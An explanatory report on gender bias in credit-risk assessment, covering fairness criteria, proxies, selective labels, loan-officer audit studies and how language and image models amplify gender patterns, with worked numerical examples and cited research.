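# Gender bias and its amplification in general-purpose AI, with credit-risk assessment as the example

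## Credit scoring, general-purpose models and the meanings of bias

Credit scoring means estimating how likely a loan applicant is to default, or fail to repay as agreed, from what the lender knows about them. Lenders have long used statistical models built for this purpose. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can now attempt the same task from a written description of the applicant. Both kinds of model learn from material produced by an unequal society, so either may rate a woman and a man with the same finances differently.

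One way to test a model for gender bias is a paired audit. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or stated sex, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ systematically, the model is biased in the sense used here. Bias in this sense means a systematic difference in outputs linked to group membership, whether or not that difference is unfair.

Judging whether two applicants are alike is also harder than it looks. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issues. The bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property in common. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the bank, investigated. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021)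 found that among nearly 400,000 New York applicants, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In most of the couples who complained, the spouses had different credit files. One spouse was named on the mortgage and the other was not, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card.

So the bank seems to have treated equivalent files the same way. A paired audit can't show whether two files describe two people equally well, because it holds the file fixed.

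### From application to interest rate

A lender starts with the application form and a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. These usually cover income, existing debt, balances carried from month to month, missed payments, and the number and age of credit accounts. Scoring companies such as Fair Isaac, which produces the American FICO score, combine the bureau data into a single number, and many lenders also calculate their own score.

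A credit-risk model is built specifically to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Its developers take a large set of old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and adjust the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new applicant, it then gives a probability of default, say 5%. The lender sets a cut-off and refuses applicants whose probability is above it. For the rest, the lender bases the size and price of the loan partly on the same estimate.

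A toy calculation shows how the price follows. Suppose money costs the lender 4% a year, and suppose it recovers 40% of the sum lent when a borrower defaults. On a one-year loan with default probability *p*, the interest rate *r* at which the lender just breaks even satisfies

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + 0.4*p* = 1.04

With *p* at 5%, the rate is about 7.4%. With *p* at 10%, it is about 11.1%. A model that wrongly doubled a woman's estimated risk from 5% to 10% would therefore cost her nearly four percentage points of interest without refusing her anything. A lower credit limit would also harm her without a refusal, so counting approvals alone will miss a good part of any bias. American lenders must explain a refusal to the applicant but, as the New York State Department of Financial Services points out, they need not explain the amount or terms of the credit they grant.

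### How a general-purpose model differs

Developers make a general-purpose model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on a very large body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict text, including how people habitually write about women and men. Nobody specifies what it should learn about women, men or money. The resulting base model does little more than continue a piece of text.

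In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and meet their standards of conduct, so that a bank could ask it questions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In another method, Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own drafts, so people need not label the harmful ones. Google's standards for Gemma explicitly cover bias and stereotyping, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the post-trained version that customers use.

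Neither stage normally includes a lender's own loan book. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, show how a researcher can still get a lending decision from such a model. They describe a mortgage applicant in a prompt and restrict the model's reply to one of two letters, A for approve or B for deny. The model assigns each letter a numerical score, called a logit. The letter with the higher logit is the decision, and the gap between the two logits serves as a measure of confidence.

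That gap is not a probability of default, and it was never corrected using the outcomes of real loans. A lender could ask the model for a percentage instead, or train it further on past loans, but would then have to check the result against real repayments, as with any other score. A general-purpose model can pick up errors about women from anything people have written, whereas a credit-risk model's errors about them come mainly from lending records.

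### How far lenders use language models

As of late 2026, language models are common in banks but rarely decide loans. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, say that language models are not standard as standalone credit-risk models and typically predict less well than established methods on tables of numbers. The performance comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have narrowed. Language models have an advantage with text because they can turn an unstructured document into variables for a conventional credit-risk model, and several research groups have proposed such hybrids. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that a language model's bias could pass through the hybrid into the credit decision, adding to any bias in the conventional model.

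Regulators' surveys are consistent with this, though none measures it directly. The newest is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's news report on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of responding firms use AI, and generative AI accounts for 56% of the AI systems they reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, a closely related category, made up 17% of use cases. The categories and respondents differ between the two surveys, so these figures don't give the exact rise, but it is surely large.

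Among the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. But no more than 9% used agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to within the coming year. Approving a loan would presumably count as approving a customer outcome, although that category is wider than lending.

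The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's banking regulator, similarly found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that touch consumers. The EBA (2025) lists fraud alerts among the most common uses. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants through a sequence of splits, such as whether income exceeds some amount. None let a model keep learning after deployment. The sample is small, and the supervisors caution against generalising from it.

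The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of responding financial firms were piloting or deploying AI in credit risk and underwriting. This figure covers all types of AI, including decision trees. In the same survey, 63% of firms had internal workflows built on foundation models from outside suppliers, for any purpose. Together, the two figures don't establish how many lenders use a language model's output in credit decisions.

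The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) may provide better data. It asks banks which techniques they use to assess creditworthiness, and lists general-purpose AI separately from supervised learning (training on examples with known outcomes). In a response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England says AI adoption is now moving into uses that include credit risk assessment.

### Why lending records are unequal

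Until the 1970s, American lenders treated sex as relevant to a woman's creditworthiness. Credit managers relied on what they called judgement or intuition. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, this often included the beliefs that women could not manage money, were unlikely to earn their own income, and would stop earning if they had children. A woman in full-time work, even one who supported her household, typically needed a man to co-sign.

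Statistical scoring was introduced in the middle of the century, partly to address this, but it only partly succeeded. Lenders still used data that carried the old assumptions, and still looked for "good character", which they now tried to calculate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act then barred American lenders from relying on sex or marital status. The Department credits the law with broadening access to credit, but adds that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men.

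The inequality persists because the permitted variables also reflect past differences in how men and women earned, borrowed and owned property. If a couple puts only the husband's name on the mortgage, on-time payments build his credit file but not hers, even if she contributes half the money. A woman may also be an authorised user of her husband's credit card, meaning that he allows her to spend on the account. Lenders may give that little weight when she applies for credit herself, though she may still end up liable for the debt, for instance in a divorce settlement. A woman who earned less, or who never held property in her own name, also has less income and fewer assets to report when she applies.

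A lender may lawfully consider all of these things, but they don't all bear on risk in the same way. A lower income makes a given repayment harder to meet, so a model that marks an applicant down for it may be predicting correctly, whatever one thinks of the reasons for the low income. A thin credit file mostly means the lender has little information about the applicant. She may be an excellent risk, but the lender can't tell.

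Lenders then use these same records to build and test new models, and the Department warns that past lending data can carry over what it calls legacy bias from an earlier product. Removing the applicant's sex from the data may not remove the bias, because other variables can act as proxies (permitted variables that carry information about gender). A lender also cannot easily check its past refusals, because it never observes whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

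### Three tests of fairness, and why they conflict

Suppose the records were perfect. There would still be a dispute about what fair treatment means, and it comes down to arithmetic. Three tests appear again and again in the research:

- **Equal approval rates.** The lender approves the same share of women and men.
- **Equal error rates.** Among people who would repay, the lender wrongly refuses the same share of women and men, and among people who would default, it wrongly approves the same share.
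- **Calibration within groups.** When the model gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% of the women with that score default, and about 10% of the men.

Each seems like a minimum requirement. In an invented example, a model sorts 200 applicants, 100 women and 100 men, into two risk bands. The lender approves the low-risk band and refuses the other. The women default less often than the men, but the argument would be the same if the men defaulted less often.

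| | 100 women | 100 men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk band (predicted default 10%): approved | 80, of whom 8 default | 40, of whom 4 default |
| High-risk band (predicted default 60%): refused | 20, of whom 12 would default | 60, of whom 36 would default |
| Default rate of the whole group | 20% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Repayers wrongly refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
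| Defaulters wrongly approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both men and women, so a score of 10% corresponds to an actual rate of 10% in each group. But it fails both of the other tests by a wide margin. A man who would have repaid is four times as likely to be turned away as a woman who would have repaid.

The lender could equalise approvals by also accepting 40 of the 60 high-risk men, chosen at random. About 24 of those would default. The default rate would then be 35% among the 80 approved men and 10% among the approved women. The scores would still be accurate, but approval would indicate a different level of risk for men than for women.

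The lender could also equalise the error rates, but it would have to randomly reject about 23% of the low-risk women and approve about 23% of the high-risk men. In each group, it would then refuse 31% of the applicants who would repay and approve 31% of those who would default. Approved men would default at a rate of 23% and approved women still at 10%, and the approval rates would still differ (54% for men and 62% for women). The lender would also have refused women it had every reason to consider good risks.

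A cleverer model would not remove the problem unless it predicted perfectly. To see why, work in odds, the number who default for each one who repays. Then

odds among the approved = odds in the whole group × (share of defaulters approved ÷ share of repayers approved)

For the women in the table this is 1/4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.9), or 1/9. For the men it is 2/3 × (0.1 ÷ 0.6), also 1/9. Equal error rates would make the ratio in brackets the same for both groups. But if the groups start from different odds, multiplying both by the same ratio leaves them with different odds, unless the ratio is zero because the lender approves no defaulters.

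Equal error rates and equal approval rates conflict for a related reason. If error rates are the same in both groups, the group with the higher default rate will have a lower approval rate, unless the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, in which case the model does not help distinguish between them.

Real scores have many more than two values, so approved women and approved men can cluster at different points below the cut-off while every score stays accurate. Calibration and equal error rates can therefore sometimes coexist. But when women and men default at different rates, the error rates can't match if the approved women and men also default equally often. The same set of decisions can thus be biased against women under one test and fair to them under another.

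American lending law divides bias differently, into disparate treatment and disparate impact. The New York State Department of Financial Services describes disparate treatment as the intentional use of a prohibited classification, such as sex, in a lending decision. It says disparate impact arises when a policy that is neutral on its face produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. A gap in approval rates does not by itself prove disparate impact, since lenders may offer different terms where creditworthiness objectively differs. The repairs in the example above, which give women and men different odds of approval at the same score, would be disparate treatment whatever the motive, because they would use sex in the decision.

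### Reproduction, amplification and the difference between words and money

Suppose the records behind a model contain the default rates in the table, 20% for women and 40% for men. A model whose average predictions are also 20% and 40% reproduces the pattern in its data. If it predicts 15% and 45% instead, it amplifies the pattern, because the link between sex and outcome is stronger in its outputs than in the data it learned from. It could also predict 25% and 35% and dampen the gap. (Researchers have several formal measures of amplification, which do not always agree.)

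A lender with good repayment data can correct amplification, which is a modelling error that shows up as poor calibration. Reproduction can be accurate, so objecting to it means objecting to the records, to the society that produced them, or to their use in deciding who gets a loan. With a general-purpose model, it is often hard to tell the two apart, because 12 trillion tokens of text provide no single default rate for women to compare the output with.

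Much of the research on language models examines how they describe people rather than what they decide, such as whether a model asked for a story about an entrepreneur makes the character a man. These studies test for stereotyping, which is applying to an individual a general association between a group and a trait or role. Unequal allocation is a difference in who gets the loan, how large it is or what it costs. A model might show one without the other, for example by writing stereotyped stories but approving women and men at the same rate, or by writing about women in business without stereotypes but quoting them a higher interest rate.

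Hybrid systems are a likely place for the two to meet, though. If a bank used a language model to summarise loan files, and the summaries described similar businesses as "ambitious" under a man's name and "modest" under a woman's, a credit-risk model that used the summaries would take those adjectives as input.

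## How unequal lending records distort a risk estimate

A credit-risk model learns from a table of past loans, with one row per borrower. Most of the columns hold what the lender knew when the person applied, and the last column, the label, holds the result the model learns to predict. Inequality can enter the table in several ways. The columns may omit something that differs between women and men, or include something that reveals the applicant's gender. Most of the borrowers may be men. The label may record a loan officer's decision rather than whether the borrower repaid. Applicants the lender refused usually have no repayment to record.

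### A missing difference and a male majority

Take applicants with the same short credit file, and suppose that 12% of the men and 8% of the women default. No column explains the gap. Perhaps part of some women's borrowing history is in their husbands' files. Suppose also that 80% of the records belong to men. A gender-blind model, one that does not receive the applicant's gender, cannot tell the two groups apart. Its best prediction for anyone with this file is the average across the records:

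0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%

A lender with a 10% cut-off will refuse everyone with this file. By its own standard, it is right to refuse the men, but the women's true risk is 8%, so it would have approved them if it had known.

Overall, the model is well calibrated, but its estimate is 3.2 percentage points too high for the women and 0.8 points too low for the men. Each group's error equals the gap between the two default rates (4 points) multiplied by the *other* group's share of the records. The male majority therefore makes the error larger for women than for men, though it doesn't create the error. If 80% of the records were women's, the model would predict a default risk of 8.8% for everyone, and the lender would approve men whose true risk was 12%.

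Raising the cut-off to 12% would get the women approved, but the lender would charge them too much. Under the break-even formula in the previous section, it would charge everyone with this file about 12.1%, when a woman's risk justifies 9.6% and a man's 12.7%. Collecting even a million more loans wouldn't help if the records had the same columns and the same share of men, because the risk estimate would stay at 11.2%.

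Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that a gender-blind model overestimates women's risk at an American online lending platform.

A column in lending records can mean different things for women and men. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring*, a guide for lenders (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), gives the example of registered property. A woman with no land, house or car in her own name may still have access to such assets through her family. A model trained mostly on men's loans will weight registered property by how much it matters for men, and will score some women too low because it applies the same weight to them.

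### What a proxy does

Proxies can bring some of the missing gender information back into a gender-blind model. Suppose the lender's form also records part-time work. Among 100 applicants with the short file, 20 women and 80 men, 7 of the women and 4 of the men work part-time. Assume that part-time work makes no difference to repayment among the women or among the men. The model will still use it, because part-timers are disproportionately women and women default less:

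- part-time: (7 × 8% + 4 × 12%) ÷ 11 = 9.5%
- everyone else: (13 × 8% + 76 × 12%) ÷ 89 = 11.4%

With the 10% cut-off, the lender now approves 7 women and 4 men. The proxy helps women as a group. Their average prediction falls to 10.7%, compared with 11.3% for the men, which recovers about 0.6 points of the true 4-point gap. The other 13 women are slightly worse off than before.

A column that acts as a proxy for gender passes on whatever link between gender and the label exists in the records, whether or not that link is accurate. The column would count against women if they defaulted more often, but also if the label recorded prejudice.

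Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, looked for such effects on Prosper, an American site where individuals fund one another's loans. They found what they call suggestive evidence of gender bias in a model that was not given the borrowers' gender. The finding is tentative, partly because they had to infer each borrower's gender.

### How much gender a credit-card record reveals

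In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to measure directly how much other customer data reveals about gender. Using a public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, they built models to predict default in twelve configurations, combining two modelling methods, three ways of handling the shortage of defaulters in the data, and versions with and without personal details such as age and marital status. They then trained a second set of models to predict each customer's gender from the remaining columns.

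The best of these guessing models reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.65. The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one woman and one man in which the model rates the woman as more likely to be a woman, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1, so 0.65 indicates a real but weak signal. The part-time column in the example above also has an AUC of 0.65, and it recovered only about 15% of the gap between women and men.

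The default models passed three standard fairness checks, with nearly equal rates of favourable predictions and nearly equal error rates for women and men. Navya and colleagues conclude that these checks miss a hidden bias. They write that "the model learns to discriminate based on these proxies", and they call fairness through blindness a fundamentally flawed strategy.

The test measures whether someone could infer gender from the columns, not whether the default model uses that information to women's disadvantage. The highest AUC was 0.65, and the models inferred gender better with age and marital status than with financial data alone.

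Navya and colleagues also used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual variables. They found that age and marital status weighed more heavily in predictions for women, and education in predictions for men. The difference for age had a t-statistic of about −7. But a t-statistic measures how confidently we can distinguish a difference from zero, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can produce a t-statistic far from zero. Age may also actually predict default differently for women and men.

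They are right that a model can pass these checks and still be biased. With the 12% cut-off, the model in the short-file example approves everybody, so it passes all three perfectly while overstating every woman's risk. Finding that error requires checking calibration separately for women and men, which isn't one of the three checks. But the model in that example gets no information about gender, and a stronger proxy for gender would make the error smaller. The Taiwanese results support a narrower conclusion, that deleting the gender column leaves some information about gender in the data.

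Among the financial variables, the credit limit and the latest bill carried the most information about gender. The credit limit is a bank's earlier decision about the same customer. If the bank set it unfairly, the risk estimate would include an unfair input even if the repayment record were accurate.

### Why the choice of label can reverse the bias

Past decisions matter even more when they supply the label. In another invented example, 100 women and 100 men have identical files, and the two groups are equally risky. Each group has 50 strong applicants, 4% of whom would default, and 50 weak applicants, 20% of whom would. Only the loan officers, who meet the applicants, can tell the strong from the weak. They approve every strong applicant, 30 of the 50 weak men, and none of the weak women.

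| What the lender trains the model to predict | Women | Men | Group the model favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by an officer, among all applicants | 50% | 80% | Men |
| Default, among approved applicants | 4% (2 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) | Women |
| Approval followed by repayment, among all applicants | 48% | 72% | Men |
| *True default rate, for comparison* | *12%* | *12%* | |

A model that learns to imitate the officers inherits their preference for men. A model that learns from repayment does the opposite, because the men in its data include weak applicants and the women don't. (Both statements assume that the model has the applicant's gender or good proxies for it. Without either, it would give everyone the same number.)

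Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under fairly general conditions, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more a model trained on outcomes among the accepted will favour that group. They call this bias reversal. It requires that the officers use information missing from the data and hold one group to a stricter standard, and that the outcome is measured without bias.

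The 4% risk estimate for women is more favourable than the 10% estimate for men but less accurate, since the true risk is 12%. A lender that relied on it would approve women who are poor credit risks and lose money on them.

The third row of the table shows the result when a lender counts every refused applicant as a failure. Rambachan and Roth show that this label, too, inherits the bias. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) lists marking all refused applicants as bad among the simple techniques popular in credit scoring.

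For a gender-blind model, the result depends on how well the other columns act as proxies for gender. If they reveal gender completely, nothing changes. If they reveal it only partly, as in the Taiwanese data, the officers' bias can widen or narrow the gap between women and men.

### What loan officers actually do

Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, tested loan officers' decisions with a paired audit. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 720 officers from 29 Egyptian microfinance institutions judged real past applications from small businesses. Jung knew the outcomes of all 50 loans, 60% of which had been repaid, and swapped male and female first names on otherwise identical forms. The officers earned money for approving repaid loans and rejecting defaulted ones, and lost money for mistakes. Jung also told them that repayment in the sample did not differ by gender.

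Without any further intervention, officers approved 75.2% of the applications under a male name and 70.8% under a female name. That is a gap of 4.4 percentage points, or 6.2%. It came mostly from the bad loans:

| Loans judged | How much more often officers approved a male name |
| --- | --- |
| Later defaulted | 14.5% |
| Later repaid | 1.2% (not statistically significant) |
| Late payments on the previous loan | 21.6% |
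| No such late payments | 3.4% (not statistically significant) |
| Credit score of 700 or below | 16.8% |
| Credit score above 700 | 0.8% (not statistically significant) |

Jung describes this as generosity towards men rather than harshness towards women, and it is the pattern in the invented example above. Loans that defaulted made up 40% of applications under male names and the same share under female names. Among approved applications, they made up about 40% under male names but 37% under female names. Jung's figures imply that a model trained on the approvals would favour men by 4.4 points, while one trained on repayment among approved loans would favour women by about 3.

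The evidence that the bias mainly affects bad loans is good but not conclusive. When Jung used a statistical model to sort the loans by predicted quality, the gap was 6.8 points among the weaker loans and 3.1 among the stronger ones, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. All 50 loans had also been approved in real life, so the experiment left out women whom officers had already rejected and may understate how harshly officers judge women.

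In a second round, Jung gave some officers a chatbot that made the same recommendation whichever name was on the form. When it wrongly recommended approving a loan that had defaulted, officers who could ask it questions followed the advice more often if the name was male. So a lender could use a neutral AI adviser and still have biased approval records.

An experiment in Chile found a larger gap in a more realistic setting. In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) had real people email consumer-loan requests to bank officers, and women's approval rate was 18% lower than men's. Their 2020 working paper of the same title describes the design. The researchers recruited 404 women and men aged 25 to 35 with similar incomes, jobs, education and credit histories, and randomly assigned each four requests to send. They had asked the officers beforehand what mix of male and female clients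 they would prefer. Officers who preferred male clients approved women 54% less often than men, and the rest showed no bias.

Half of the officers had read official statistics showing that Chilean women repay better than men. According to the published version, the biased officers changed their beliefs but kept discriminating as before. If so, their approvals partly reflect a preference for male clients, and a model trained to imitate them would learn that preference as if it were information about risk. The experiment ended with the officer's decision, so it can't show whether the extra men they approved would have defaulted more often.

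Chile's actual lending records show little of this. Montoya and colleagues also analysed the banking regulator's data on instalment-loan requests from 2013 to 2016 and found almost no gender gap in approvals after adjusting for borrowers' characteristics. This may be because women and men who apply differ in ways the data don't capture, or because banks steer them to different officers. Officers may also treat an unknown young person who emails them differently from an ordinary customer.

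Approval can also be the wrong measure. The Economic Research Forum (2019) summarises an experiment at a large Turkish bank in which officers approved women and men at the same rate, but were 30% more likely to require a guarantor when the entrepreneur appeared to be a woman. A label that records only approval would hide this difference. A label based on repayment might also mislead, since a guarantor may step in to pay. Jung suggests that the bank's applications were too good for leniency towards weaker male applicants to show up in its approvals.

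In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied an Asian micro-lender whose staff favoured women, partly because they believed women were better risks and partly because of a preference that did not change with evidence. Among people who would repay, the staff's approval rate was 9.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. For a model trained on the loans the staff had approved, the gap was 7.5 points.

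This fits poorly with the theory of bias reversal, which predicts that if staff approve weaker female applicants, a model trained on repayment should become less favourable to women. Hu and colleagues simulated staff with neither bias, retrained the model on the loans those staff would have approved, and found that women's advantage shrank to 5.6 points. The real staff's favouritism had therefore been making the model more favourable to women. A likely explanation is that the simulated staff decided mainly from recorded facts such as income, education and past repayment, while reversal depends on officers knowing things that the data leave out. The published version, *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also reports that models reproduce the staff's biases but generally shrink them.

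### The applicants whose repayment nobody sees

Hu and colleagues could measure these gaps only because the micro-lender had once approved every applicant for a month. Normally a lender observes repayment only for the people it accepted, a situation called selective labels. In the short-file example, the lender refuses all the women, so it never collects the repayment data that would reveal their 8% risk. Retraining the model on its later loans would therefore not correct the mistake.

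The distortion can be very large. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Among the loans it had accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% in the random sample. In a simulation by the same researchers, testing a model on accepted applicants suggested that about 1% of the loans it approved would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. The gap in the records is even wider on Prosper. Investors funded only 8% of the 247,443 requests in Fu and colleagues' data, so the other 92% have no repayment outcome.

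Selective labels also make it harder to check a model for gender bias. A lender can compare approval rates for women and men, but it can't compare error rates because it doesn't know how many of the applicants of each gender it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a measure based on accepted applicants misses any disparity among the rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

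Even a comparison of approved borrowers is easy to misread. Caire and Fernandez Vidal, who have worked with more than a hundred lenders in developing markets, say they have very rarely seen men repay on time more often than women. They infer that lenders hold women to a higher standard. They may well be right, since leniency towards weak male applicants would produce this pattern. But a single, accurate risk cut-off for both sexes could also produce it, if approved women tend to be further below the cut-off than approved men. Because of this problem, known as inframarginality, Coots and colleagues avoid relying on raw default rates.

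Lenders can try to predict how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a method of this kind and still concluded that the potential gains for a credit-risk model are modest. The predictions have to be based on accepted applicants, who may not resemble those refused. Approving some applicants at random shows directly whether they repay, but it is expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans Monedo made at random went bad.

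## When a model exaggerates the pattern in its data

Even a model trained on perfect records could exaggerate them. That seems odd, because training consists of fitting the model to its data. Suppose 60% of the examples in a training set link a role, say bank manager, to a man and 40% link it to a woman, and nothing else in the examples helps to tell which. The model that fits these data best gives a probability of 60% to a man. So far there is no amplification. The share of men in its answers then depends on how it turns the probability into an answer:

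- If it always gives the likelier answer, 100% of its managers are men.
- If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, 60% are men.
- If it picks at random with the temperature set to 0.5, about 69% are men.

Temperature is a setting that developers or users choose when a language model generates text. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.5 the power is 2, which gives

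0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69%

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model comes to choose the more likely answer every time, and as it rises above 1, the answers move towards an even split.

Always giving the more likely answer is right 60% of the time, whereas picking answers in proportion to their frequency is right only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). A developer who judges the model by the accuracy of single answers will therefore choose the first rule, which removes women altogether.

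A lender's cut-off can exaggerate a difference in the same way. Suppose that, among applicants with short credit files, 8% of women and 12% of men default. A model that uses gender could estimate both risks exactly. If the lender refused anyone with an estimated risk above 10%, it would approve every woman and refuse every man in this group, so a 4-point gap in default rates would become a 100-point gap in approval rates. If it instead lent to everyone at break-even interest rates, the gap between women's and men's rates would be roughly in line with the gap in their risks.

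The model's probabilities themselves can also exaggerate the pattern, but a good fit to the data limits how much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, considered the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. In the manager example, this chance is 52% in the data and 100% for a model that always answers "man". They proved that the difference between the model's chance and the data's cannot exceed the square root of the model's excess prediction error (its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data). The answers of a model with almost no excess error therefore can't be much more uniform than the data.

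Instruction-tuned models are often far from that point. Skobelev and colleagues gave four small models questions from three opinion surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real respondents. After further training on about 3,000 real answers, all four came within 10% of the human level. These general opinion questions don't measure gender bias, but the results suggest that more data of the right kind can correct this sort of uniformity.

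### Measuring amplification in labelled images

The standard way of measuring amplification comes from image labelling. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated

bias towards women = images with a woman ÷ (images with a woman + images with a man)

and did the same for men. Amplification is the score in the model's labels for new images minus the score in the training images, for whichever gender had more than half of the training images.

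Women were 67% of the cooks in the training images but 84% in the model's labels, an amplification of 17 points. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5.0 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. A second model, which labelled 66 kinds of object, averaged 3.6 points. Activities and objects with a more lopsided gender split in training tended to show more amplification.

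Both models choose the highest-scoring combination of labels. If a person in a kitchen is hard to see, the link between cooking and women can determine the gender label, much as the 60% does in the manager example.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure can get even the direction wrong. Here is one of their cases, with painting as the activity:

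| | Painting | Not painting | Share painting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 men | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 30 women | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Women in the data are twice as likely as men to be painting, although 30 of the 50 painters are men. A model that labeled every woman and no man as painting would exaggerate the link between women and painting. But Zhao and colleagues' measure treats painting as a male activity because most of the painters are men. Men's share of the painters would fall from 60% to zero, giving a score of −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

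The corrected measure compares how often the model predicts painting for each gender with how often people of that gender actually paint. A change counts as positive if it strengthens the link between gender and painting in the data, after allowing for how many women and men there are. Here the rate rises by 33 percentage points for women and falls by 33 for men. Both changes strengthen the link, so the score is +0.33.

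Wang and Russakovsky also separated two directions of prediction. A person's gender may affect the model's prediction of the activity or object, or the activity or object may affect its prediction of the person's gender. In Zhao and colleagues' results, men's share of the images labelled with a keyboard rose from 70% to 83%. This increase came from the second direction, because the model predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard. In the first direction, it missed keyboards in pictures of men. A lender has no need to predict anyone's gender, so the direction that matters for lending is from gender to predicted default.

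They then found that a simple adjustment removed nearly all the amplification in the object labels. The model had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, the original measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 2.1. Much of this well-known result therefore came from the position of the cut-off.

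A risk model can still be unfair when it shows no amplification. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but its false-alarm rate differed widely between two racial groups. The same can happen with a calibrated credit-risk model.

### How amplification changes during training

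In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for causes of amplification in experiments where they controlled the bias. They took standard collections of small images and randomly divided the types of object into two classes, which a neural network had to tell apart. They also inverted some of the images to stand in for gender. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. They then trained many networks and applied Wang and Russakovsky's measure.

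The networks consistently exaggerated the link between inversion and class, except when there was no link to exaggerate or the link was already perfect. The exaggeration generally increased as the link grew stronger, until the link was close to perfect.

Amplification was lowest in a network of intermediate size and rose as networks became smaller or larger. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on easy cues such as inversion, while a large one can combine the object and the inversion to make more confident predictions. Developers can also constrain a network by penalising large weights. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would have left some avoidable bias.

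Once the dataset was reasonably large, adding more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also low with very small datasets, probably because the networks memorised quirks of individual images without properly learning the link.

Amplification varied greatly during training. It was strongest early on, fell as the network became more accurate, and rose slightly again near the end. The early peak occurs because inversion is much easier to recognise than the type of object. When 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other are inverted, a network that looks only at inversion is right 80% of the time. Relying on inversion is the fastest way to reduce errors, but the network's predictions then match inversion 100% of the time, while the true classes match it only 80% of the time. Later the network learns to recognise the objects and depends less on inversion.

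To test this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so the network had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the type of object served as the group. After this swap, the network dampened the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended two images, one showing the group and one showing the class. The network amplified the bias only when the group image was clearly more visible.

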